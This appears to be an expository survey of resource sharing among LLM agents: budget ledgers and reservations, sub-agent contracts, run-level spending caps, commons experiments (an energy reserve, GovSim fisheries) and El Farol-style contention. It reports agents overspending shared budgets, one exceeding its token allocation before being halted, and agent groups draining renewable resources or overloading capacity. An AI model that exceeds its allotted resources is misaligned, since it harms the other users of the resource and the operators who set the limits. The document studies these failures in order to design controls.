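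Suppose a group of agents has spent $99 of a shared $100 budget. Agent A checks the balance, sees $1 left and starts a call that will cost $0.75. The ledger records the cost only when the call ends. Agent B checks before then, so it also sees $1 and starts its own $0.75 call. Each call is within the balance its agent saw, but together they bring spending to $100.50. Ten agents doing the same would bring it to $106.50. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which operations happen first.

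The remedy is to reserve money before the call and settle the account afterwards:

1. A asks for $0.75. In one indivisible step, the ledger checks that the money is there and sets it aside, which leaves $0.25.
2. B asks for $0.75, and the ledger refuses before B's request reaches the provider.
3. A's call turns out to cost $0.60. The ledger records that amount and releases the other $0.15, so $0.40 remains for either agent.

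Spending is now $99.60. The first step must be indivisible, because otherwise B could read the balance after A reads it but before A's money is set aside.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a reservation, which sets aside part of the budget before a call, from a plain advance check, which only rejects a call that won't fit. If a call breaks off and its usage is unknown, the system charges the full reservation. Every charge to an agent also counts against the budgets of its parent and each agent further up the chain.

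Khan reproduced the race in a small experiment. Agents that shared a budget without reservations overspent in all 30 runs, while three versions with proper safeguards never did. One of the three was an ordinary counter with a lock, which lets only one agent at a time change the balance. Khan's own tool uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that would spend the same budget twice, so the protection doesn't depend on the programmer remembering to add a lock.

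The ledger has to reserve enough for an expensive call even if the call turns out to be cheap, so it can reject calls that the budget could cover. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. If the $0.75 calls actually cost $0.15 each, the last dollar could pay for six of them, but the ledger would reject the third because only $0.70 would be left. Counting the tokens precisely beforehand brings the reservation close to the true cost but adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. The reservation can also be too small for reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering. Khan notes that providers bill for this text and that the usual cap on output doesn't limit it.

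### Budgets for sub-agents

Ye and Tan make the budget part of a contract that an agent receives with its task. They write the contract as

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

I and O specify the input and the required output, and S lists the tools and skills the agent may use. R limits resources such as tokens, web searches and dollars. T sets the start and the maximum duration. Φ sets the criteria for success, and Ψ sets the conditions that end the contract early, which include using up any one of the resources.

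An agent that delegates work issues contracts of its own, and here a conservation rule applies. If it has a budget of B and gives its k sub-agents budgets b₁ to bₖ, then

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

The rule applies at every level, so a sub-agent that recruits helpers can only divide the budget it received, and adding agents doesn't increase the total.

Ye and Tan recommend keeping 10–15% of the budget in reserve. With 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three sub-agents can have 30,000 each. If the first finishes after using 22,000, its unused 8,000 join the reserve in a common pool, and the coordinating agent can give some of those 18,000 to a sub-agent that needs more. The initial shares can be equal, based on estimates of each subtask's difficulty, or negotiated.

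The conservation rule limits how much budget agents hand out, which can differ from how much they spend. Ye and Tan's software learns a call's token use only after the call returns. It can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget, so a sub-agent with 1,000 tokens left can still start a call that uses 10,000. Reservations would prevent most of this overspending. They complement the conservation rule by stopping agents from spending the same budget twice, while the rule stops a parent from promising it twice.

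The software stops an agent that exceeds its budget and keeps a record for whoever set the allocation. It doesn't use the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons. Most agents exist for one task, so a penalty can't improve their later behaviour.

### What the four experiments found

Ye and Tan tested the contracts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two of Google's smaller models. In the first experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions. Each pair of agents attempted 70 programming problems twice. With a contract, they had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on how much they had used. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

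Average use fell 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower. The success rate fell from 60.0% (42 of 70 problems) to 52.9% (37 of 70). That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with only 70 problems, a real loss of this size could easily go undetected. The contracted agents still used fewer tokens per solved problem, about 6,500 compared with about 58,000.

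The token budget can't have produced the saving, because no run came near the 50,000-token limit. The reported variance among contracted runs is 10.1 million, and a single run that reached the limit would alone have contributed about 31 million to that variance. The saving must have come from fewer rounds, the updates or both. This is good evidence for limiting loops and telling agents about costs, but it doesn't show what happens when a hard token cap takes effect.

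The second experiment tested delegation among three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, who worked in sequence on 50 topics. They shared a budget of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the total, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Even a 15% reserve would not have covered that overrun. The quality of the reports varied much less with contracts, though mostly because one run without a contract failed badly. Excluding that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower with contracts.

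In the third experiment, an agent solved 50 logic puzzles under three contracts that allowed different amounts of reasoning and time.

| Contract | Time limit | Reasoning tokens | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 s | 0 | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | 60 s | 718 | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | 90 s | 1,519 | 86% | 10% |

Ye and Tan interpret this as a trade-off between quality and resources: the balanced contract used 75% more tokens than the urgent one and solved 16 percentage points more puzzles. But timeout rates also differed by 16 points. If a puzzle that timed out counts as unsolved, the longer time limit, rather than the extra reasoning, could explain the whole gain. Varying one limit at a time would show whether the extra reasoning helped.

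In the fourth experiment, single agents worked on 24 urgent crisis communication tasks. A contract with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds cut token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything, while an agent with one finished the same task.

### One budget for the whole run

Companies often set spending caps on an API key, a team or a month. Microsoft, in its account of a cost-control system called TokenOps, argues that the right unit is the run, meaning all the work on one task from the first model call to the last. A run may include retries, sub-agents and services that use different keys or providers. Software that checks requests one at a time can't detect when many individually cheap calls belong to the same expensive task. TokenOps therefore attaches a run identifier to every call and charges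 them all to one ledger.

Microsoft's first version let agents overspend a shared budget. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs, and each counted only its own spending, so a $2 limit allowed $2 for each agent, or $4 in total. This could have happened even if the agents took turns. A shared ledger fixed the fault. By default, however, TokenOps checks a local copy of the ledger and updates the shared one after each call. This is faster, but it can let two simultaneous calls through on an outdated balance. A strict check avoids outdated copies but needs a network request before every call.

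A budget cap can sometimes stop a runaway agent, although Microsoft claims it can't. Microsoft itself concedes that LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, can stop a loop if all the calls use the same team's key. In Khan's test, LiteLLM stopped agents one call too late because it checked the cost after each call returned.

The better reason to limit each run is to protect the other runs. If ten runs share a key with a $100 cap and one of them loops, the cap limits the loss to $100 but also stops the nine that were working properly. A limit of $10 per run confines the damage to the one that looped. An organisation still needs the overall cap, because enough runs at $10 each can add up to any sum.

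In Microsoft's own tests, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26 out of 27. The sample is small, and a run could count as a success without giving a correct answer. The effect on quality matters because TokenOps saves money partly by switching to cheaper models, but it has not been measured.

### When a cap interrupts useful work

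A hard cap can stop an agent that is nearly finished. The organisation has then paid for most of the work but gets no result, when a little more money would have completed it. Microsoft acknowledges that halting a legitimate run "causes the outage you were trying to avoid".

TokenOps therefore intervenes at about 80% of the budget, switching to a cheaper model and prompting the agent to answer from what it already has. It halts a run only if the run reaches the cap, keeps looping or has too little money left for its next call, and an operator can then resume it. HiveMind likewise issues a warning before an agent reaches its token ceiling. Warnings alone are less reliable. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their instructions.

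*MeterRouter* (2026), a system that chooses a model for each agent in a group, checks before each call that the agent can afford a useful answer. It rules out any model for which the price of the input, the price of the shortest acceptable output and a reserve add up to more than the money left. With 10 cents left and a reserve of 3, for example, it considers only models that could give an acceptable answer for 7 cents or less. The remaining money then sets the maximum length of the answer. If no model is affordable before the first agent starts, the system refuses the task without making any call.

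This doesn't help with a task that looks cheap at the start but turns out to be long. Deciding whether such a task deserves more money requires an estimate of how close it is to completion and what the result is worth. Microsoft has not yet built a way to make that estimate, and a spending ledger can't provide it, because a run that needs one more call can have the same balance as one that will loop forever.

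## A renewable reserve drawn on by four agents

Unlike a spent budget, a fishery refills itself, at a speed that depends on how many fish are left. A common model of this is logistic renewal. If S is the amount left, K is the most the resource can hold and r is its growth rate, each round adds

r × S × (1 − S/K).

Growth is slow in a nearly empty fishery because few fish are left to breed, and it stops in a full one because there is no room for more. It peaks when the stock is at half of capacity, where it equals rK/4 for a growth rate r and capacity K. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that users can take every round without running down the stock. With a capacity of 100 and a growth rate of 0.4, the peak is 10 per round, at a stock of 50. At a stock of 20 or 80, growth is only 6.4.

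The table follows such a reserve from a level of 50 when four agents take 3 each, or 12 in total.

| Round | Level at start | Renewal | Taken | Level at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 43.9 |
| 6 | 39.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 37.1 |
| 9 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| 12 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 13 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 6.4 |
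| 14 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

The reserve loses 2 in the first round and 7.3 in the thirteenth. The agents get 164.8 in total and then nothing, because an empty reserve doesn't renew. If they had taken 10 per round, they would have passed that total in round 17 with the reserve still at 50. The longer they wait, the more they have to cut back. In round 1, cutting back from 12 to 10 would hold the reserve steady, but by round 12 they would have to cut back to 6.3.

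### Four users of one energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* tested whether language models avoid this decline. Four copies of the same model played electricity users who shared a reserve. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and xAI's Grok-4.3. The reserve could hold 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and started at 30, the level at which it renewed fastest.

Each user had a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and a demand of 10 kWh by night, 3 of which it could switch off. A round went as follows:

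1. By day, each agent divided its surplus between its own battery and the shared reserve.
2. At night, it decided how much flexible demand to switch off, which the researchers call curtailment.
3. Its battery covered as much of the remaining demand as possible, and it could request the rest from the reserve.
4. If the requests exceeded what the reserve held, every agent received the same fraction of its request. The utility grid supplied whatever was still missing, as expensive "fallback" energy.

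Heavy use also wore the reserve out, especially when the agents drained it below 30% of its capacity.

An agent that stored its whole surplus was still short by 2.75 kWh a night, so the four agents together needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. They could not communicate or see one another's past choices. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maintain "your own operational continuity" and a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone. It contained no request to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents saw the reserve's current level and expected renewal each round, but they were not told that the run would last 24 rounds.

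The researchers changed only the growth rate, and with it the ratio of demand to peak renewal. When peak renewal was 13.75 kWh, the ratio was 11 ÷ 13.75, or 0.8. They also tested 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Above 1.0, the reserve cannot meet the whole demand indefinitely, but the agents can still preserve it by drawing less. At 1.2, peak renewal is 9.17 kWh, so the group is 1.83 kWh short each night. Each agent could cover its share by switching off 0.46 kWh, about 15% of its flexible demand. If the reserve runs dry, each agent has to replace or do without the full 2.75 kWh, six times as much.

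### Where the reserve starts to fall

The main measure is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve renews fastest. A round counts as 0 if it ends at or above that level and as 1 if it ends with the reserve empty. If that level is 30 and a run ends half its rounds at 30 and half at 15, its gap is 0.25.

Each model played ten runs at each ratio. The table gives the average gaps. For the ratio of 1.2, it then gives the average round in which the reserve ran out, counting only runs where it did, and the group's total fallback energy.

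| Model | Gap at 0.8 | Gap at 1.0 | Gap at 1.1 | Gap at 1.2 | Round when empty | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 19.8 | 16.8 kWh |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 17.0 | 39.7 kWh |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 14.3 | 28.4 kWh |

All three models preserved the reserve while renewal could cover their demand, and depleted it as soon as renewal could not. For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At 1.2, the average level fell below the point of fastest renewal between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve effectively empty. The agents faced the consequences late, using more than 93% of the fallback energy in the second half of the run.

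Slow renewal was not the cause. The researchers also ran a version with a growth rate of 0.9 and raised demand to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. The gaps were larger still, from 0.630 to 0.717.

### What selfish but patient users would do

Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture even though each correctly judges his own interest. The researchers computed two benchmarks to test whether the same was true of the energy reserve's users. Both benchmarks score a user's service by its losses, counting a kilowatt-hour of curtailment as half as bad as a kilowatt-hour of fallback.

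The first benchmark is a social planner, which picks one policy for all four users to maximize the group's total. It shows whether the users could have preserved the reserve. The second benchmark is open access, in which each user picks the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. The calculation searches for a point at which no user can gain much by switching policies.

Both depend on a discount factor, which sets how much the next round counts compared with the present one. At 0.95, service ten rounds from now counts for 0.95^10, or about 60%, of service tonight. At 0.90, it counts for about 35%.

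At 0.95, the planner preserves the reserve in every condition, so depletion was avoidable. Selfish users under open access also preserve it, because they bear a quarter of any damage and an empty reserve leaves them worse off every night from then on, which can outweigh a small saving now. With many more users, each would bear a smaller share, and the same patience might not be enough to preserve the reserve. The table shows the reserve gap under open access as users become more patient, next to the range of the three models' averages.

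| Condition | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0.132–0.355 |
| Ratio 1.2 | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 | 0.394–0.576 |
| Ratio 1.2, fast renewal | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.630–0.717 |

Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, because selfish users who cared enough about later rounds would have held back. The researchers conclude that the models behaved like "impatient optimisers", with a discount factor of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. On this reading, the agents failed because they lacked foresight, and they would have done better even by their own private goals if they had been more patient.

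### How much this says about foresight

The conclusion depends on how long the agents should have expected the run to last. If a run has a fixed chance of continuing after each round, a discount factor can represent that chance. A factor of 0.95 means an expected length of 20 rounds, and 0.90 means 10. Nobody had told the agents what length to expect, and an agent that expected only ten rounds could drain the reserve without making a mistake.

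Even over the actual 24 rounds, draining the reserve was not always the worse choice. At a ratio of 1.2, preserving it would have meant switching off up to about 44 kWh across the group, equivalent to 22 kWh of fallback in the benchmarks. Gemini's and Grok's groups did worse than that. GPT's group used 16.8 kWh of fallback, not counting whatever it switched off. It also ended with an empty reserve, which would have left it worse off on every later night.

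The comparison with impatient optimisers also fails under fast renewal, where open access at 0.90 leaves a gap of 0.193, less than a third of the gap any of the models produced.

A much simpler rule fits Grok's behaviour better: store the whole surplus, switch nothing off and request whatever is missing. With the experiment's settings but without the slow loss of capacity, this rule nearly empties the reserve in round 14 at a ratio of 1.2. It gives a gap of 0.58 at that ratio and 0.32 at 1.1, close to Grok's 0.576 and 0.355. The same rule keeps the reserve intact at 0.8 and 1.0, so the good results at those ratios are not evidence of restraint. GPT's agents did hold back a little, requesting about 9.5 kWh a night over the first 12 rounds, compared with 10.2 under the rule.

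The lack of foresight is real, at least for Grok, but it looks more like a failure to calculate about the future than a low value placed on it. *Draining the Energy Commons* notes that limited planning or a poor grasp of renewal could also produce this pattern.

The prompt may have encouraged the simple rule. It told agents to limit both fallback and curtailment, and curtailment was the most direct way to save the reserve. It described fallback as expensive but didn't quantify either, so the agents never learned that the benchmarks treat curtailment as the smaller loss. The researchers tried only this prompt, and a different wording could change the result.

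The agents had enough information to work out a fair share. At a ratio of 1.2, the agents' prompt included the expected renewal for the first round, 9.17 kWh, and the fact that all four users had the same role. An equal share was a quarter of the renewal, or 2.29 kWh, which is less than the 2.75 kWh each agent would later need.

Two of the three models are small versions from their model families, and the main runs used low reasoning effort. More reasoning can help, but not reliably. With high effort at a ratio of 1.2, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, Grok's hardly changed, and GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, though that rise could be chance.

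### GovSim, the earlier fishery

Lack of communication is another possible explanation, and an older experiment allows a test of it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each agent privately chooses its catch, the simulation reveals all the catches, and the agents then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery has collapsed.

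Five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, less than the 60 they want. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grazing land or a river that factories pollute.

A run survives if the resource lasts all 12 months. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version, for 15 runs in all. GPT-4o did best, surviving 8 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus survived 7, GPT-4-turbo 6, Qwen-110B 3 and GPT-4 1. The other eight models in the main comparison never survived, and several of them exhausted the resource in the first month.

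Removing the discussion increased overuse by 22% for the four models that survived more than 10% of their runs. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. But these agreements were fragile, and GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3% when the researchers added a newcomer whose goal was to maximise its own profit.

Piatti and colleagues blamed the failures on the models being unable to work out the long-term effects of greedy choices. When asked to choose a catch on their own, the models picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which revisited the simulation, suggests the same cause.

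To help the agents see the consequences, Piatti and colleagues drew on the question "What if everybody does that?", a moral test associated with Kant. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also told the agents the sustainable amount, which many of the models could not calculate reliably. The improvement may therefore come from being given that amount as much as from the moral question, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

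### What newer models score

Some newer models do much better in a fishery with plenty of fish. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a version of GovSim in which each of the five agents needs 7 units per round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. At the usual capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 units a round, and the group needs 35. GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents going for the full 12 rounds in each of its five runs. GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 80% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way, with fish lasting in every run but fewer than two of the five agents left at the end on average.

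GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect score probably came from its agents taking only what they needed, rather than from foresight. Their total catch works out at exactly 7 units per agent per round, the minimum each required. Rehm also ran a version in which the lake's capacity shrank to 65, so it could supply only 32.5 units a round. The group could still have survived by saving during the early rounds of plenty, but GPT-5.4 Mini's agents went on taking about 7 each, and every run ended after eight rounds. As with the energy reserve, agents of the same model take what they need, and the resource lasts only if it happens to renew fast enough to meet those needs.

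Communication alone doesn't solve the problem when supplies are tight. Rehm's agents could talk to each other, yet across all eight models the whole group survived in 52.5% of runs with ample fish and in 5% when capacity shrank to 65. At a capacity of 56, where the catch could not feed five agents for long, every group lost at least one agent.

Rules that the agents wrote themselves helped only a little more. Rehm let them propose laws as short programs, vote on them and live under the ones that passed, much as Ostrom's villagers made their own rules. With ample fish, survival rose to 75%, but the improvement is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At a capacity of 65, survival stayed at 5%.

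At a capacity of 56, the agents often proposed laws to remove members so that the rest could eat, but voted down nearly all of these proposals. Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has removed someone. A shared fund of 100 units raised the success rate at this capacity from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because the agents voted to distribute the fund and no longer had to decide whom to remove. Extra reasoning raised the success rate by the same amount, but all of those successes involved removing members.

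Newer models can still do badly in the original game when agents can't communicate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim this way with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model. With ordinary reasoning, groups lasted an average of 26.5% of the 12 rounds, or about three. The survival rates above are a different measure, since they count only runs that last to the end. One method of asking agents to predict one another's behaviour raised the average to 46.5%, but another lowered it to 16.4%, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

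Their own method raised the figure to 85.2%, or about ten rounds. It has each agent first decide whether what one agent takes is lost to the others. If so, the agent divides the resource into shares and takes only its own. Agents that run the same model tend to arrive at the same division, so they can coordinate without exchanging messages. The fair-share calculation could have served the same purpose in the energy experiment.

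Scores also depend heavily on the rules of the game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o3 survived all their runs, while o4-mini survived 40%. But the temptation to take from the pool is much weaker than in GovSim, because each agent also earns a quarter of what remains. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point but reduces its share of the remainder by 0.75. When one agent could move last and take everything that was left, GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to zero.

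Stronger models tend to sustain the resource for longer. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), runs with smaller models collapsed early when the resource grew back slowly. In a richer setting, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted around 30 rounds. These scores don't show that newer models can manage a commons in general, because a model that succeeds with ample supplies can fail every time when supplies shrink.

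### Which compute resources renew

*Draining the Energy Commons* presents its reserve as a model for shared computing capacity and rate-limited services, but tests neither. Most of these resources don't renew like a fishery, because how fast a rate limit, budget or processor becomes available again doesn't depend on how much of it is left.

The difference changes what agents should do. Suppose an account can hold 100 permits, gains 10 a minute and starts at 50. Agents that use 12 a minute will empty it in 25 minutes, but can then use 10 a minute indefinitely. In the table at the start of this section, agents that took the same amount from a reserve with logistic renewal emptied it in 14 rounds. Leaving permits unused in the account has no lasting benefit, and once it is full, new permits are wasted. The restraint that saves a fishery would only slow these agents down, though they still need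 a queue when the account is empty.

Some shared resources are more like the fishery because heavy use reduces what they can supply later, as in a retry storm or on Chen and colleagues' overloaded graphics processors. But these resources recover once the load falls, while an empty fishery does not.

Resources that depend on people's decisions may be a closer match. A company that sees its agents waste this month's budget may approve a smaller one next month, and volunteers who have to review too much poor work may stop reviewing. Neither response has to follow a logistic curve. Even the energy experiment borrowed its curve from biology, and its researchers say a study of physical storage would need to include outside generation and limits on charging. An operator can check whether supply falls in the period after heavy use. If it does, a cap on each period's use may have to be well below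 the most the resource can supply.

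## A fixed capacity contested by many agents, and the rules proposed for it

When a resource has a fixed number of places each round, the hard part is deciding which agents use it and which wait.

The standard model of this situation is the El Farol bar problem, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. People decide at the same time, without talking to each other, whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed.

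### Four agents and two places

Suppose four agents share a resource with room for two, and each flips a coin to decide whether to ask for a place. The four coins can fall in 16 equally likely ways.

| Agents that ask | Ways | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Both places empty |
| 1 | 4 | One place empty |
| 2 | 6 | Both places filled |
| 3 | 4 | Overload |
| 4 | 1 | Overload |

The resource overloads 31.25% of the time. Now suppose the four agents are copies of one model that read the same history and reach the same answer, so either all four ask or none does. Even if they ask in only half of the rounds, which keeps average demand at two, they overload the resource half the time and leave it empty the other half.

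Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, describe the difference with a formula. If each of N agents asks with probability p, and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The variance is 1 for four agents that flip separate coins (ρ = 0) and 4 for four agents that always make the same choice (ρ = 1). Average demand is the same in both cases, so checking only how often each agent asks would not reveal the difference.

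### Language models against a coin

Mori and Johnson ran this game 43 times with language models, using three or four agents, one or two places, and 30 to 100 rounds. Each agent received the number of players, the capacity, and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. It could not communicate with the other players and was not told that they were language models. An agent gained a point if it asked for a place and there was room, or if it stayed away and too many others asked. Otherwise it lost a point. Most prompts also gave the agent a personality, such as caution, optimism or a belief that patterns repeat.

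In the main comparison, four agents competed for two places. Small models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%. Both groups overloaded it much more often than agents deciding by coin flip would. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models are better at finding patterns in a short history, and so act on the same patterns at the same time.

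But the agents were told to maximise their own scores, and flipping a coin doesn't do that. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent that asks wins whenever at most one other asks, which is half the time. An agent that doesn't ask wins only when all three others do, which is one time in eight. Each agent therefore has a reason to ask more often, until all four ask about 65% of the time. The resource then overloads in about 57% of rounds, and each agent wins about 28% of rounds, compared with 31% if all four flipped coins. This is Hardin's dilemma on a small scale, and it could explain the small models' 53.8%.

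Self-interest doesn't explain the larger models' result, because they would have scored better by asking less often. If four agents ask independently and equally often, an overload rate of 72.5% means that each asks about 74% of the time. At that rate, an agent would win about 41% of rounds by staying away and only 17% by asking.

Agents that ask too often will overload a resource even if their choices are unrelated. In runs where three agents with the same personality competed for one place, their choices were almost uncorrelated, yet three optimists overloaded it in 89% of rounds. Trend-followers did so in 81%, contrarians in 70% and cautious agents in 25%. If each agent had asked at random with a probability of one third, the rate would have been 25.9%. Changing a line or two of the prompt thus changed the overload rate by up to 64 percentage points, while the gap between small and larger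 models was 19 points. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personalities and other settings may have differed between the small-model and large-model runs, so comparing those runs doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

They also used a clustering algorithm to sort all 154 agents into three behavioural groups.

| Group | Share of agents | Rounds in which the agent asked | Rounds in which it asked and the resource overloaded | Longest spell without a place |
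|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 73.5 rounds |

The names are confusing because the "Opportunistic" agents asked most often. Three of the Conservative agents went 100 rounds without getting a place. Mori and Johnson call the groups tribes, but the agents could not talk to each other, and the researchers had set the algorithm to find three groups. The groups also partly reflect the prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the optimists and trend-followers ended up in the Opportunistic group, and 58% of the cautious agents ended up in the Conservative group.

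The reported figures are inconsistent if the 72.5% overload rate comes from the four-agent runs with larger models. In those runs, 19 of the 20 agents fell into the Aggressive group. With two places, an overload occurs only when at least three of the four agents ask for one, so at a rate of 72.5% the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Nineteen such agents alone would push the average for the 42 Aggressive agents above the reported 20.6%.

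### When more capable agents do worse

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents that ran very small models, of 124 to 410 million parameters, and competed for one to six places. He made the population more sophisticated by mixing different models, letting agents learn from their results, and letting them sense and join groups of similar agents. These additions generally increased overload when there were places for fewer than about half the agents, and reduced it when there were more. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric vehicles should give them identical, cheap software if it has two charging stations, and diverse models that learn if it has five.

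In the simplest population in this comparison, each agent decided at random whether to ask for a place. Johnson set the probability of asking to the number of places divided by the number of agents. The result under scarcity therefore shows that random choice with a well-calibrated probability beats these small models, but such simple software would need somebody to set that probability correctly.

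It also doesn't confirm that larger models do worse. Sophistication here means diversity, learning and group-sensing, not model size. Mori and Johnson compared model sizes with two places for four agents, the point where Johnson's curves cross and sophistication should make little difference. For now, the only evidence that more capable models raise overload is one uncontrolled comparison, in groups of four, of models that newer ones have replaced.

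Johnson reports that some agents profit while the group fails. An agent wins a round by using the resource when it has room or by staying away when it overloads. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents of one type won 84% of rounds, although it overloaded in 91.5%. They must therefore have won most of their points by staying away.

### One input, one choice

Experiments with newer models give better evidence that identical agents act alike. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The target was one-third participation, and the whole group's loss grew as its participation moved further from that target. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random string irrelevant to the task.

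GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choice. When all four agents had the same identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with an expected 19% and 22% if the agents had chosen independently. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently reduced these figures only to 61% and 69%. The agents all had the same goal, so this was a coordination failure, like those Hogg described in distributed systems.

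The same group then tested agents competing for computing capacity. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. The larger server could take six jobs per round and the smaller could take two. In one test with GPT-6 Luna, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose the larger server. The ten it turned away all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all went back. This happened in each of 12 groups. When the researchers hid the request counts, the jobs finished sooner.

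In a second test, nine jobs remained with one round left, and the agents saw a record showing that the larger server had recovered from a failure. Together, the two servers could have completed eight jobs. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to the larger server and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many to the smaller one and completed 4.9 on average.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each prompt without saying what it was for.

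| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The last two columns used the same prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together, so the gain came from the differences within each group. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and kept sending everything to the larger server. When given an explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and the rest to the larger one, it followed the rule and completed 7.46 jobs on average.

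With a scheduler, all eight jobs would be completed, so randomness is a second-best option for agents that have no scheduler. Crowding also does no harm if the popular server has room. When only six jobs remained, sending all of them to the larger server did not reduce the number completed.

### What if everybody did that?

The Kantian question that helped agents in GovSim has no simple answer here. If everybody asks, the resource overloads, and if everybody stays away, it goes unused. The question becomes useful only when an agent considers rules that involve chance. If all four agents in the first example ask with probability p, each wins with probability

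p(1 − p) × [1 + p(1 − p)].

This is highest when p is one half. Each agent should therefore want everyone to ask with probability one half, but self-interest leads them to ask 65% of the time.

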